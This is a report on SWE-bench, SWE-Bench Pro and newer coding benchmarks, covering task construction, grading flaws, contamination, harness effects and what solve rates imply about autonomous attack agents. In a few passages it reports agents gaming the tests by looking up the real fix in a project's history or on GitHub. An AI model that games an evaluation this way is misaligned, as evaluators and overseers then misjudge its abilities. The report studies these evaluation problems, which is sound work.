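# How reliably AI agents complete new, multi-step software tasks, and what this says about autonomous attack agents

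## How SWE-bench tests a coding agent

SWE-bench tests how well artificial intelligence (AI) can repair and extend real software. Its problems come from public software projects whose developers have already solved them. An AI system receives a description of the problem and the project's code from before the fix, then changes the code. Automatic tests that the system has not seen check whether the change works. A group based at Princeton University published SWE-bench in 2023, and it and its successors became the usual measure of AI coding ability. AI companies include the scores in their launch announcements, and *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) describes how other companies use them to decide which tools to buy.

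In June 2026 the best model solved more than 95% of the tasks in the most widely quoted version of SWE-bench, where each task is a single reported problem. Success rates are now modest only on longer work, where a system has to carry a project through many hours or many connected requests, and on a few tests with stricter grading. These results bear on the argument that if AI systems often fail at long and unfamiliar software work, then systems that break into computers without human help should often fail too, and the threat from them is limited. The premise of that argument is out of date for SWE-bench's own tasks.

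### Models, agents and repositories

A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict what text comes next. It reads and writes in *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. Its *context window* is the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once, including its instructions, any code it has opened and its own earlier output. When SWE-bench appeared, GPT-4 had a context window of 32,768 tokens and Claude 2 had one of 100,000. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), an evaluation of a recent Anthropic model, lists a context window of a million tokens. The average project in SWE-bench is still far larger, with 438,000 lines of code, or more than four million tokens at roughly ten tokens a line. A model therefore has to find the relevant part of the code before it can repair anything.

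On its own, a language model only produces text. The *harness* is the software that gives it tools, manages its context and runs it in a loop. An *agent* is a language model working in such a loop, where it reads, runs commands, edits files and sees the results until it stops. A *run* is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the first instruction to the final grade. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on agents, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) report that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness. They also warn against confusing a long task with a long context. The number of actions a task requires doesn't depend on the size of the model's context window, and a harness can help a model with a short window complete a long task by summarising along the way.

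A *repository* holds a project's files and a record of every past change. Each recorded change is a *commit*. An *issue* is a written bug report or feature request. To resolve an issue, a developer submits a *pull request*, a proposed set of changes that the project's maintainers can review and merge into the code. A *patch* is a file that specifies which lines to add and which to remove.

### How a task is built and graded

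To build *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started with about 93,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a public code host. They kept only those that the maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's test files, since a developer who edits those files has probably added a test for the issue. This left 11,407 candidates.

The researchers next filtered the candidates by running the new tests on the old code, then running them again after applying the developer's repair. They kept a candidate only if at least one test failed the first time and passed the second. They also threw out projects that would not install, and tests that called a function by a name that only the repair had introduced, because nobody could guess the name from the issue. This left 2,294 tasks. More than half come from two projects, with 850 from Django,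 a framework for building websites, and 386 from the mathematics library SymPy.

The researchers removed all changes to the tests from each surviving pull request. The remaining changes form the *reference patch*, the human-written solution that the benchmark treats as correct. The tests go into a separate file, along with two lists of test names. The "fail-to-pass" tests failed on the old code and passed after the repair, so they show whether the issue is resolved. The "pass-to-pass" tests passed before the repair and must still pass afterwards. These regression tests catch a repair that breaks something else. Sixty percent of tasks have exactly one fail-to-pass test, and the median number of other tests per task is 51.

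The agent sees the text of the issue and the repository as it was just before the fix. The text can include comments on the issue, but only those posted before the developer's first commit, to keep out descriptions of the solution. The agent does not see the reference patch or the hidden tests that will grade its work. It can run the project's existing tests or write new ones.

A program grades each run automatically. It fetches a clean copy of the old repository, installs it, adds the hidden tests and applies the agent's patch. If the patch can't be applied, the program tries to fix its formatting, and if that fails, the run scores zero. Otherwise, the program runs the test files that the original pull request changed and checks the result of every test on the two lists. All of them must pass, so a patch that passes 50 of 51 tests scores zero. A test missing from the results counts as a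 failure. The program never compares the agent's code with the reference patch. The benchmark score is the *solve rate*, the share of runs that pass all the listed tests for their task.

### One task from start to grade

The task with the label django__django-11099 takes its number from a pull request to Django. It concerns usernames. Grosse, in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, reported that two of Django's checks on new usernames, one for plain English letters and one for international characters, let through names that end in a line break. Both checks compare the name with the same regular expression, a compact notation for patterns in text:

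`^[\w.@+-]+$`

The `^` marks the start of the name. The square brackets list the permitted characters, which are letters, digits, the underscore and four punctuation marks, and the plus sign after them means one or more. The `$` is supposed to mark the end, but in Python it also matches just before a line break at the end of the text, so "alice" followed by a line break counts as a valid name. The symbol `\Z` matches only at the true end.

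An agent starts with this report and a copy of Django, which averages about 407,000 lines of code across the Django tasks. A good run takes only a few steps. The agent searches the repository for the name of the check, opens `django/contrib/auth/validators.py` and finds the pattern twice. It replaces `$` with `\Z` in both places, may try a username with a line break to confirm that Django now rejects it, and stops. The harness saves the agent's changes to the files as a patch.

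The reference patch makes the same two changes. Grosse had also suggested replacing `^` with `\A` at the start of the pattern. The developer who took on the repair confirmed that the two symbols behave alike in these checks and went back to `^`. An agent that follows the bug report exactly will therefore write code that differs from the reference patch, but it should still pass because both versions accept and reject the same names.

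To distinguish the old code from the repaired code, a fail-to-pass test has to check that Django rejects a name ending in a line break. The unrepaired pattern accepts the name, so it fails the test. The regression tests check for the opposite mistake, such as a new pattern so strict that it rejects legitimate users' names.

This task is small even for SWE-bench. The bug report explains the cause and makes the fix nearly obvious. The fix changes two lines in one file, while the average reference patch changes 32.8 lines across 1.7 files. The task is also public, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) shows Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproducing the fix when given only the task's label.

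### Verified and Pro

Some tasks were less clear than the Django one. Their tests rejected correct repairs, or their issues could reasonably be read in several ways when the tests covered only one. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three judging each task independently, and in August 2024 it released the 500 that passed their review as SWE-bench Verified. For the next year and a half, a "SWE-bench score" in a launch announcement usually meant a score on Verified.

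In 2025, the data company Scale AI released *SWE-Bench Pro*, a harder version of SWE-bench with 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories. Of these, 731 are public, 858 are held in reserve, and 276 come from the private code of start-ups. The average reference patch is about three times as long as in the original benchmark, at 107.4 lines across 4.1 files. Deng, Da and colleagues estimate in the accompanying paper that the tasks would take a professional engineer hours to days. Scale AI also changed what the agent receives. According to Scale Labs' current home page for the benchmark, human experts turn loose notes and commit messages into a problem statement and a list of requirements that specify what the software should do but not how. Grading works as in the original benchmark, where the new tests must pass and the existing ones must not break.

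Scores on all three versions rose quickly. The latest figures for Verified and Pro on a laboratory's own page are in the system card that Anthropic published in June 2026 with its models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. A system card is a long report on a model's abilities and risks.

| Date | Benchmark | Best score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | SWE-bench, all 2,294 tasks | 1.96% (Claude 2) | Jimenez and colleagues |
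| February 2026 | SWE-bench Verified | 80.9% | OpenAI |
| June 2026 | SWE-bench Verified | 95.5% (Claude Mythos 5) | Anthropic |
| September 2025 | SWE-Bench Pro, public tasks | 23.3% (GPT-5) | Scale AI |
| June 2026 | SWE-Bench Pro, public tasks | 80.3% (Claude Mythos 5) | Anthropic |

Fable 5, the general-use version of the same model, came within a point of Mythos 5 on both benchmarks. Anthropic averaged each figure over five attempts.

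The rise from 2% to 95% overstates how much the models themselves improved. In 2023, they were not working as agents. A keyword search picked files from the repository, the researchers pasted them into the prompt, and the model wrote a patch in one go without running any code. With room for 27,000 tokens of context, the search missed every file that needed editing in almost half of the tasks. Even when Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 exactly the files that the reference patch edits, it solved only 4.8% of the tasks. The two scores also come from different sets of tasks, since the 2% covers the full set, including problems of the kind that OpenAI's reviewers later removed as unfair.

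Scores on SWE-bench Pro are easier to compare over time because its public tasks have stayed the same, but the test conditions have changed. GPT-5 scored 23.3% at launch, and at its high reasoning setting it now has 41.8% on Scale Labs' leaderboard. Some entries on that leaderboard had a cap on cost and a limit of 50 turns (a turn is one reply from the model and the actions that follow from it), while others had no cap on cost and a limit of 250 turns. Much of GPT-5's gain probably came from the larger allowance. The leaderboard's top score is 61.5%, well below Anthropic's 80.3%, but it has no entry for Mythos 5 or Fable 5, so the gap reflects differences in both models and harnesses. A difference of a few points between two companies' announced scores means little unless the harness and budget were the same.

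OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, citing faulty tests and models that had seen the solutions in training, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped Pro from its coding index in mid-June because some models had copied answers from a project's history. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that scores on Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months and estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken.

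By November 2026, AI labs had begun to advertise scores on other benchmarks. The results table in *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's page for its new model that month, doesn't include any SWE-bench score. Its two coding scores are 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0 and 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2. The first version of FrontierCode gave an agent one issue at a time, but graded the patch against the project maintainers' own criteria as well as hidden tests. The first version of FrontierSWE gave an agent 20 hours for each of 17 large engineering problems.

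## What a passed test does and does not show

A solve rate measures how often an agent's patches pass the tests. A patch can pass without fulfilling the request, or fulfil the request in code that none of the project's maintainers would merge. Some tests also fail patches that do everything the request asked for. People who read a solve rate in a launch announcement still tend to take it for the share of requests the agent fulfilled, the share of its patches that maintainers would accept, or a sign of how useful the agent would be at work.

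### Correct patches that fail

By early 2026, scores on SWE-bench Verified had almost stopped rising. The best score had gone from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. It examined the 138 of 500 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every problem they flagged. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 tasks had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible for people as well as models. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests enforced implementation details that the request had left open. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the request didn't mention. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

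The task pylint-4551 has tests that are too strict. Pylint is a tool that checks Python code and includes a program that draws diagrams of a project's classes. The task is to make those diagrams show type hints, which are labels in Python code that mark a value as text, a number and so on. The developer who did the work wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the new tests import by name but which isn't mentioned in the issue. An agent that puts the same logic in a function with any other name produces correct diagrams but scores zero, because the test file crashes on its import line before it checks any diagrams. The creators of SWE-bench had tried to filter out tests of this kind but missed these, and OpenAI's own reviewers approved the task in 2024.

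The tests in sympy-18199 cover more than the task description. The task concerns a SymPy function, `nthroot_mod`, which finds whole numbers x for which xⁿ and a given number a leave the same remainder when divided by p. When a is a multiple of p, x = 0 is always a solution, but according to the issue, the function leaves it out, for example when a is 17 × 17, n is 5 and p is 17. The developer's pull request fixed this bug and two others from separate issues, and it extended the function to moduli that are not prime. The benchmark's task description includes only one of the three issues, but its tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the bug in the description but failed the tests for the other two.

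The flawed tasks come to about 82, or 16% of the benchmark. The research group Epoch AI put the share lower, at 5% to 10%, partly because every task comes from a repair that maintainers had merged. That is a weak reason, since a good repair can come with tests that nobody else's repair would pass. Epoch AI's page for the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, now carries the label "Flawed". OpenAI's count is probably also too low, because it looked only at tasks that o3 had trouble with, a method that finds overly strict tests but is likely to miss lenient ones.

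### Broken tasks and a score that is too high

OpenAI then audited the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, the replacement it had recommended. It published the result on 8 July, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. An automated filter used the instructions, the tests and earlier attempts by models to flag 286 tasks as suspect. OpenAI reviewed those tasks in two ways. In the first review, agents built on Codex, its coding agent, explored each repository, ran the tests and studied how past attempts had failed, and then a researcher made the final call. This review classed 200 tasks as broken, 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers examined each flagged task and formed a view from the request, the tests and the reference patch before looking at the automated analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%. Neither review covered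 the 445 tasks the filter had not flagged.

OpenAI sorted the flaws into four kinds. The first two, overly strict tests and unstated requirements, are the problems already seen in the pylint and SymPy tasks. The third is a misleading request, which points the agent towards behaviour that the tests reject. The Decoder describes an Open Library task whose instructions called for a single space while the hidden test required two, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail. The fourth is a test that checks too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix passes. The engineers named this as the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agent review named it in 4.1%.

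OpenAI traces most of this to where the tasks come from. Developers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, and they settle whatever the issue leaves vague by talking to each other. Without that conversation, the issue, the code and the tests often don't match. When OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro, it asked for benchmarks that experienced developers build for the purpose, but did not name a successor.

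Claude Mythos 5 scored 80.3% on Pro, more than would be possible if no agent could pass the tasks the audit found broken. The highest possible score would then be about 73% by the agent review's count and 66% by the engineers'. Lenient tests explain some of the excess, since they make a broken task easy to pass. But counting those tasks as passable only raises the ceiling to between 75% and 77%. Mythos 5 must therefore have passed at least 26 tasks that, according to OpenAI, had unfair tests or misleading instructions, and more if it failed any of the sound ones. The same calculation for Verified gives a ceiling of about 84%, against a score of 95.5%.

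Some of these passes may be legitimate, because "broken" includes tasks that are merely very hard to pass, and a model that knows a project's conventions might well choose the name or format that the hidden tests expect. Others may come from models that had already seen the solution, in training or in the project's version history. In their survey, Chen and colleagues attribute a substantial share of reported SWE-bench solves to weak tests or leaked solutions. Whatever the proportions, a lead of a few points near the top of such a benchmark is poor evidence that a model is better at engineering.

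Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, estimated how often Pro's tests get the verdict wrong. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* (May 2026), it drew 30 random tasks from each benchmark, ran ten configurations of leading models three times, and had a language model judge independently whether each patch solved the problem. Pro's tests accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time, compared with 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE's. Datacurve has an interest in the result, the language model judge can also make mistakes, and 30 tasks is a small sample.

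Still, the rates are useful for seeing how such errors add up. Suppose the first applies to all wrong patches and the second to all correct ones. If an agent writes a correct patch in a share t of its runs, its expected score is then

score = 0.76 × t + 0.085 × (1 − t)

A flawless agent would score 76%, close to the ceiling that OpenAI's audit implies and again below the 80.3% that Mythos 5 reached. The Decoder's *Anthropic ships Claude Opus 4.8 as a "modest but tangible improvement"* gives 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on Pro. By this formula, that score would correspond to correct patches in about 74% of runs, because the tests wrongly fail more patches than they wrongly pass. The exact figure is unreliable, but the direction of the error matters for any argument from AI unreliability, because some of the failures in a middling score are the test's errors rather than the agent's.

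### One model, several scores

The harness also affects the score. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, ran several models on Pro with a plain harness that offers only a command line, then reran the OpenAI models in Codex. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares the results with the developers' own figures, and Scale AI lists three of the same models on its public leaderboard.

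| Model | Scale AI | CAIS, plain command line | CAIS, Codex | Developer's own figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | – | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | – | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 56.7% | – | 53.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.9% | 51.4% | – | 51.6% |

Scale AI's figures have a margin of error of about 3.6 points either way. Even so, the order of the two strongest models depends on who ran the test. GPT-5.4 leads Claude Opus 4.6 by seven points on Scale AI's leaderboard but trails it by six in CAIS's plain harness. The smallest model, GPT-5.4 nano, gains almost 15 points from Codex and then scores higher than the full GPT-5.4 does with a plain command line.

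The table only partly supports the suspicion that developers inflate their own results. OpenAI reported higher scores than any CAIS measured for the same models, but Scale AI's score for GPT-5.4 was slightly higher than OpenAI's, and CAIS's score for Claude Opus 4.6 was higher than Anthropic's. Access to the answer may explain some of the differences. CAIS hid each project's history and blocked GitHub after it found agents looking up the real fix, and other testers may not have done so.

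The choice of tasks also affects the score. When Scale AI launched Pro, GPT-5 solved 23.1% of the public tasks and 14.9% of those from start-ups' private code, while Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% and 17.8%. Scale AI sees the drop as a sign that models do worse on code they have never seen. The private projects may also be harder, and scores can vary greatly between projects. In some public repositories, every model solved fewer than 10% of the tasks, while in others certain models solved more than half.

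The harness results mean that a model's low score is weak evidence that it would also do poorly as an attack agent. The score measures what the model did with one set of tools and one budget, and an attacker can choose better tools and a larger budget.

### What maintainers would merge

A maintainer may still reject a patch that passes fair tests. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, studied this in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for three Verified projects: scikit-learn, a machine-learning library; Sphinx, which generates documentation; and pytest, a testing tool. The patches covered 95 of Verified's 500 tasks and came from five models, the oldest an early Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5.

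The maintainers saw only patches that had passed the hidden tests, and METR counted those that failed as rejected. They reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they would in real life, but didn't know whether a person or a model had written the code. They either accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave a reason.

Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also mixed in 47 of the original human-written patches, which the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%. Acceptance rates were on average 34.9 percentage points below the test scores before this adjustment and 24.2 points below after it, with a standard error of 2.7 points for the adjusted gap. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed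 the tests.

The gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, and the reasons for rejection also varied. Many patches were rejected for quality problems, such as wordy code or disregard for the project's conventions. Others passed the tests but broke something elsewhere in the code or did not fix the reported problem at all. OpenAI's audit of Verified was poorly suited to finding tests lenient enough to pass such patches.

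METR also expressed the gap in terms of time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it is expected to succeed half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers' decisions. Both numbers involve extrapolation because most Verified tasks are short, so METR relies only on the finding that the gap is large.

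One of METR's checks seems to contradict OpenAI's finding that many of Verified's tests are unfair. Maintainers looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one of those issues. If so many tests were unfair, more of the failed patches should have been valid. But the sample was small, and METR did not draw it at random. Also, OpenAI's engineers judged the tests while METR's maintainers judged particular patches, and a patch that fails an unfair test can still be bad.

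METR warns against reading the result as a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had a single attempt and got no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after the first review. METR thinks better instructions could remove many of the quality problems. Another reason for caution is that all five models date from 2024 and 2025, and none of the models that now score above 90% on Verified took part. But METR also made the review easier by telling the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which would count against a real pull request.

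### Grading the quality of the code

In 2026, the data company Snorkel AI and collaborators at Princeton and the University of Wisconsin–Madison released Senior SWE-Bench, a benchmark designed to fix problems with both the requests and the grading. It has 100 tasks, half of them public, from 12 open-source projects.

The requests read like messages from a colleague. In one, the writer reports that a database's replication lag keeps growing until someone restarts the system, mentions when the trouble seems to start, and asks the agent to find the cause. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* prints this 549-character message next to a 5,888-character request from Pro, for a different task, that specifies the functions to write and their inputs and outputs. Giving the agent the names in advance avoids the `get_annotation` problem, but few programmers ever receive a request like that.

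For new features, Senior SWE-Bench has a second agent write tests to fit each submitted solution, following a human expert's recipe, so that the choice of function names doesn't affect the grade. Snorkel AI checks this method on each task by running it three times on the reference solution and three times on the unchanged code. It keeps the task only if the reference solution passes every time and the unchanged code never passes.

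A patch that passes all the behavioural tests counts towards the "basic" solve rate. To count towards the "tasteful" solve rate, it must also meet a list of design requirements, avoid bloat, follow the project's conventions and compare acceptably with an expert's solution. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, judge how the patch compares with the expert's code and how well it follows the project's conventions, and Snorkel AI averages their scores.

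Agents rank differently when their patches are judged on quality as well as on whether they work. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports that in early July GPT-5.5 had the highest basic rate, 56.8%, but a tasteful rate of only 15.9%, while Claude Fable 5 had a basic rate of 46.5% and a tasteful rate of 29.1%. On the newest leaderboard, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with a tasteful rate of 39.3% and a basic rate of 61.8%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 36.8% and 60%. More than a third of these two agents' working patches still fall short on quality, a year after the last of METR's agents came out.

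Judging quality introduces its own errors. At the end of July, Ehrenberg (2026), in *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion*, announced a move from one run per model to three and from one judge to a panel of two. On the new leaderboard, the same GPT-5.5 model had a tasteful rate of 29.5%, nearly double its earlier figure, although its basic rate had fallen to 52.6%. The increase could come from the extra runs, the settings or a change in how the judges treated this model's style, but not from a generally softer standard, because the panel gave slightly lower marks on average than the single judge. The leaderboard also has no human entries, and a second human expert might score well below 100%, since METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the human patches they saw.

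The basic rate is the more relevant of the two for attack agents, because an intruder's program only has to work once, while maintainers have to keep working with the code they merge. Even on that measure, the best models fail more than a third of these tasks, so maintainers' preferences don't fully explain the failures.

### Usefulness at work

An agent's solve rate is weak evidence of how much it helps a programmer. In early 2025 METR found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, even though the best models of the time could already solve 40% to 52% of Verified's tasks on their own. METR suggests that the gap between passing tests and satisfying a maintainer makes the slowdown slightly less surprising, since somebody has to find and fix whatever the tests missed.

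A benchmark also leaves out much of the job. Someone has already decided what needs doing, written it down and prepared a working copy of the project, and nobody has to read the result. For Pro, human experts wrote the detailed requirements that an employer would otherwise have to write. An agent with a high solve rate can therefore save little or no time.

A rejected patch can still be useful, because it may contain most of the solution and a developer who finishes it could save time. METR applied a softer standard to the same patches, which counted a patch as a success if a maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to acceptance. Scores were again roughly half the test scores, so counting near misses does not close the gap for those agents. But the study compared finished patches rather than working time, and the slowdown was measured with tools that are now almost two years old. As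 a more direct measurement, METR proposes timing how long agents and people each take to bring a patch through review to a finished state.

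## What makes a software task new to a model

On 1 September 2026, Vals AI's leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified listed Claude Opus 5 at 97%, about 13 points above the ceiling that OpenAI's audit implies. Memorization could explain some of the excess, because the benchmark's bug reports, fixes and tests had been on the public internet for years. A score that depends on memorization is a poor predictor of performance on tasks that are new to the model, and a task can be new in several ways.

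### Four senses of "new"

Whether a task is new depends on the model. A bug that a developer fixed in March is new to a model whose training data ends in January, but that model's successor may have trained on the fix.

A task is new in the narrowest sense if it has an *unseen solution*, meaning that the training data contains neither the fix nor any text that reveals it, such as a release note. The code around the bug may still be familiar. A task has an *unfamiliar codebase* if the training data contains little or none of the repository, so the agent has to read the code to learn the project's names, layout and conventions. It is an *unfamiliar kind of problem* if the training data has few problems, in any project, that can be solved the same way. A task has *no known method* if nobody has yet worked out how to do it. Such a task always has an unseen solution, but most tasks with unseen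 solutions are routine.

Novelty is separate from difficulty and length. Difficulty is the chance that a skilled engineer who starts without the answer will fail, and length is the amount of work, usually measured in engineer hours. If a start-up's private code had the same fault as Django's username check, the repair would be new to every model but short and easy. Writing a replacement for the database program SQLite is a long, hard task, even though SQLite's public source code was very probably in the models' training data.

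Many benchmark tasks pose a familiar kind of problem even though the model hasn't seen their solutions. DeepSWE, Datacurve's benchmark, uses tasks that its writers invented for real projects. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* quotes one in which the agent must extend the ABS programming language so that a programmer can write `value[start:end:step]` to take, say, every second character of a text. The solution was never part of ABS, so it should be unseen. But Python has had the same notation for decades, and its implementation is public, so the agent has to fit a well-known feature into a small interpreter.

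The same goes for most of the newest tasks. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) had engineers write 100 change requests for projects they knew well, and never published the solutions as fixes. They compared every task with 499,647 records from 93 public benchmark datasets and found no duplicates, although a minority of tasks touch the same component as a public task. However, 98 of the 100 tasks are changes to public projects whose code is probably in the training data, so the paper describes the benchmark as a test in familiar-looking code. Some tasks also start from old, unresolved bug reports, where the problem is public and only the fix is new, unless someone has already explained the fix in the discussion.

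A model's memory can also mislead it. *TEA-Bench-BR* (2026), a benchmark in which agents turn clinical specifications into code, includes a task that keeps the name of a famous clinical instrument but changes its rules. An agent that writes the version it remembers will get the task wrong.

### What models remember

*Contamination* is the presence of a benchmark's tasks or solutions in a model's training data. It differs from finding the answer during the test, as some agents did in the project histories of SWE-Bench Pro. A tester can prevent that by locking down the environment but can't remove what a model learned in training, so researchers have to infer contamination from the model's behaviour.

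For its February 2026 audit, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in Verified. GPT-5 had the task's label, description, reference patch and tests. Over 15 turns, it could reword its questions, change the other model's instructions or write the opening words of that model's reply. After each turn, a judge model rated how much the other model had revealed about the task beyond what was in the prompt. If the rating was "strong", another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. OpenAI's staff reviewed the examples they published.

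All three models could recite parts of some tasks or their solutions. In the most striking case, Gemini recited the django-11099 fix from the label alone. GPT-5.2 received a label and half a sentence about Django making a needless database query when a username is missing. It named the right file and function and wrote out the new line of code, including the check for a missing password, which the hint did not mention.

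The published example from Claude Opus 4.5 shows that the model knew the codebase, but not whether it had seen the solution. Asked about a task from the astronomy library Astropy, Opus named the file and the function and quoted a comment and the code beneath it word for word. The reference patch deletes that code, which was in Astropy's public source before the fix, and the question had already mentioned that the fix stopped a certain conversion. Opus could therefore have learned the passage from the project itself without ever seeing the patch.

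OpenAI's test shows that contamination exists, but not how common it is, because OpenAI published examples without a count. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimate how common it is. Their human experts split each issue in Verified into pieces and revealed them one round at a time, from broad to specific, to a model that had no access to the repository. After each round, the experts checked the model's response for details that the prompt had not contained. Every model tested showed clear signs of leaked data on more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled parts of the actual patch or tests on more than 18%. The lower figure is safer to rely on because the 65% includes cases where a model only named the right file or function, which anyone who knows Django well can often guess from a bug report.

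GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and these show most clearly how recall can raise a score. One of them, django-14725, is to add a way for a web page to edit existing records without creating new ones. The hidden tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the request does not specify. In its reasoning before writing any code, GPT-5.2 mentioned an `edit_only` parameter that Django might have added around version 4.1 or 4.2, noted that the code in front of it might be older, and went ahead. According to OpenAI, this information came from Django's release notes. One line in a list of new features was enough to supply the name, so the model did not need to have memorised the patch.

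Those 31 tasks, which have unfair tests, make up 6.2% of Verified. If GPT-5.2 solved all of them from memory, they added about six points to its overall score. Memory may also have helped on tasks with fair tests, by letting the agent find the right file sooner.

An agent can reproduce part of a fix from memory and still fail the task. In *SaltBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 solved 13 of 15 tasks from Verified with a limit of 40 tool calls. In both failures, it wrote lines from the real fix before opening anything that could have shown them, then ran out of calls.

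### Scores on new material

The most direct way to avoid contamination is to test models on code that nobody outside a company has seen. Scale AI did this with the private tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. In 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 4.9 points lower on these than on the public tasks, and GPT-5 scored 8.2 points lower. With only 276 private tasks, the drop for Opus 4.1 could be due to chance, but the drop for GPT-5 is too large for that.

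Stronger models also score lower on private code than on public code. As of 14 September 2026, GPT-5.4 had 43.4% on Scale AI's private leaderboard, 15.7 points below its public score. Muse Spark 1.1, which leads both leaderboards, had about 51.5%, a drop of 10 points. Both models ran in the same harness on both sets. Other rows are less useful for this comparison. GPT-5, for example, is listed at 14.9% on private code and 41.8% on public code, but the private score dates from 2025 and the public score comes from a later run with a larger allowance, so much of the 27-point gap is unrelated to novelty.

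Despite the falls, the best private score in September 2026 was more than twice the best public score from a year earlier. A better harness probably contributed, but memorised answers to the public tasks could not have raised scores on code the models had never seen.

Pro's public tasks have weaker protection. Scale AI chose projects under "copyleft" licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code, hoping that AI companies would leave such code out of their training data. When OpenAI ran its questioning test on Pro, it found fewer and milder cases than on Verified, and no model reproduced a complete patch. Scale AI also holds back 858 tasks from similar public projects. Scores on these would be a better check for leaks than scores on start-ups' code, because the held-back tasks should be about as hard as the public ones. However, Scale AI has said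 it will not put those scores on its public leaderboard.

Another approach is to keep replacing the tasks. The SWE-rebench leaderboard uses recent issues, whose fixes are too new to be in most models' training data. In its December 2025 results, Gemini 3 Flash Preview solved 57.6% of the tasks and the larger Gemini 3 Pro Preview solved 56.5%. Old rounds become less useful as new models are released with later training data, which can include the fixes.

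DeepSWE avoids that problem as long as nobody publishes its solutions. It has 113 tasks in 91 repositories and five languages. The agent gets a short request, and the solutions need about 5.5 times as much code as those in SWE-Bench Pro. In mid-2026, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, GPT-5.5 solved 70% of the DeepSWE tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 58% and Gemini 3 Flash solved 5%. By October, Vrdoljak and colleagues report, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra all scored between 71.4% and 72.3% on version 1.1 of the benchmark.

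Gemini 3 Flash solved more than half of SWE-rebench's recent issues but one in twenty of DeepSWE's tasks, although it should not have seen the solutions to either. Differences in the harness and grading may explain part of the gap, but most of it must come from the size and difficulty of the tasks.

ExpertCrowd-SWE, run from 1 to 10 October 2026, supports the same conclusion. Its requests have a median length of 148 words, and the median reference solution changes 471 lines. Claude Opus 5.5 earned 67.3% of the available credit and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, but only 26.6% and 23.4% of their runs met every requirement. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which scores about 72% on DeepSWE, met every requirement in 3% of its runs. Tasks in both benchmarks require unpublished changes to mostly public code, so novelty cannot explain the gap between DeepSeek's two scores. Vrdoljak and colleagues chose final tasks for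 ExpertCrowd-SWE that were hard for current models, and they grade more criteria per task than DeepSWE does.

### Rebuilding programs that models have read

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) is useful here because it combines well-known software with very long tasks. It uses 200 open-source programs, from small command-line tools to SQLite and the video converter FFmpeg. The agent gets the finished program and its manual, but no source code or internet access. It can run the program to see what it does, but file permissions prevent the agent from reading or decompiling the program. The agent has to write new code, in any language, that behaves the same way. Hidden tests, with a median of 770 per task, compare the outputs of the two programs, and the agent solves a task only if its code passes all of them.

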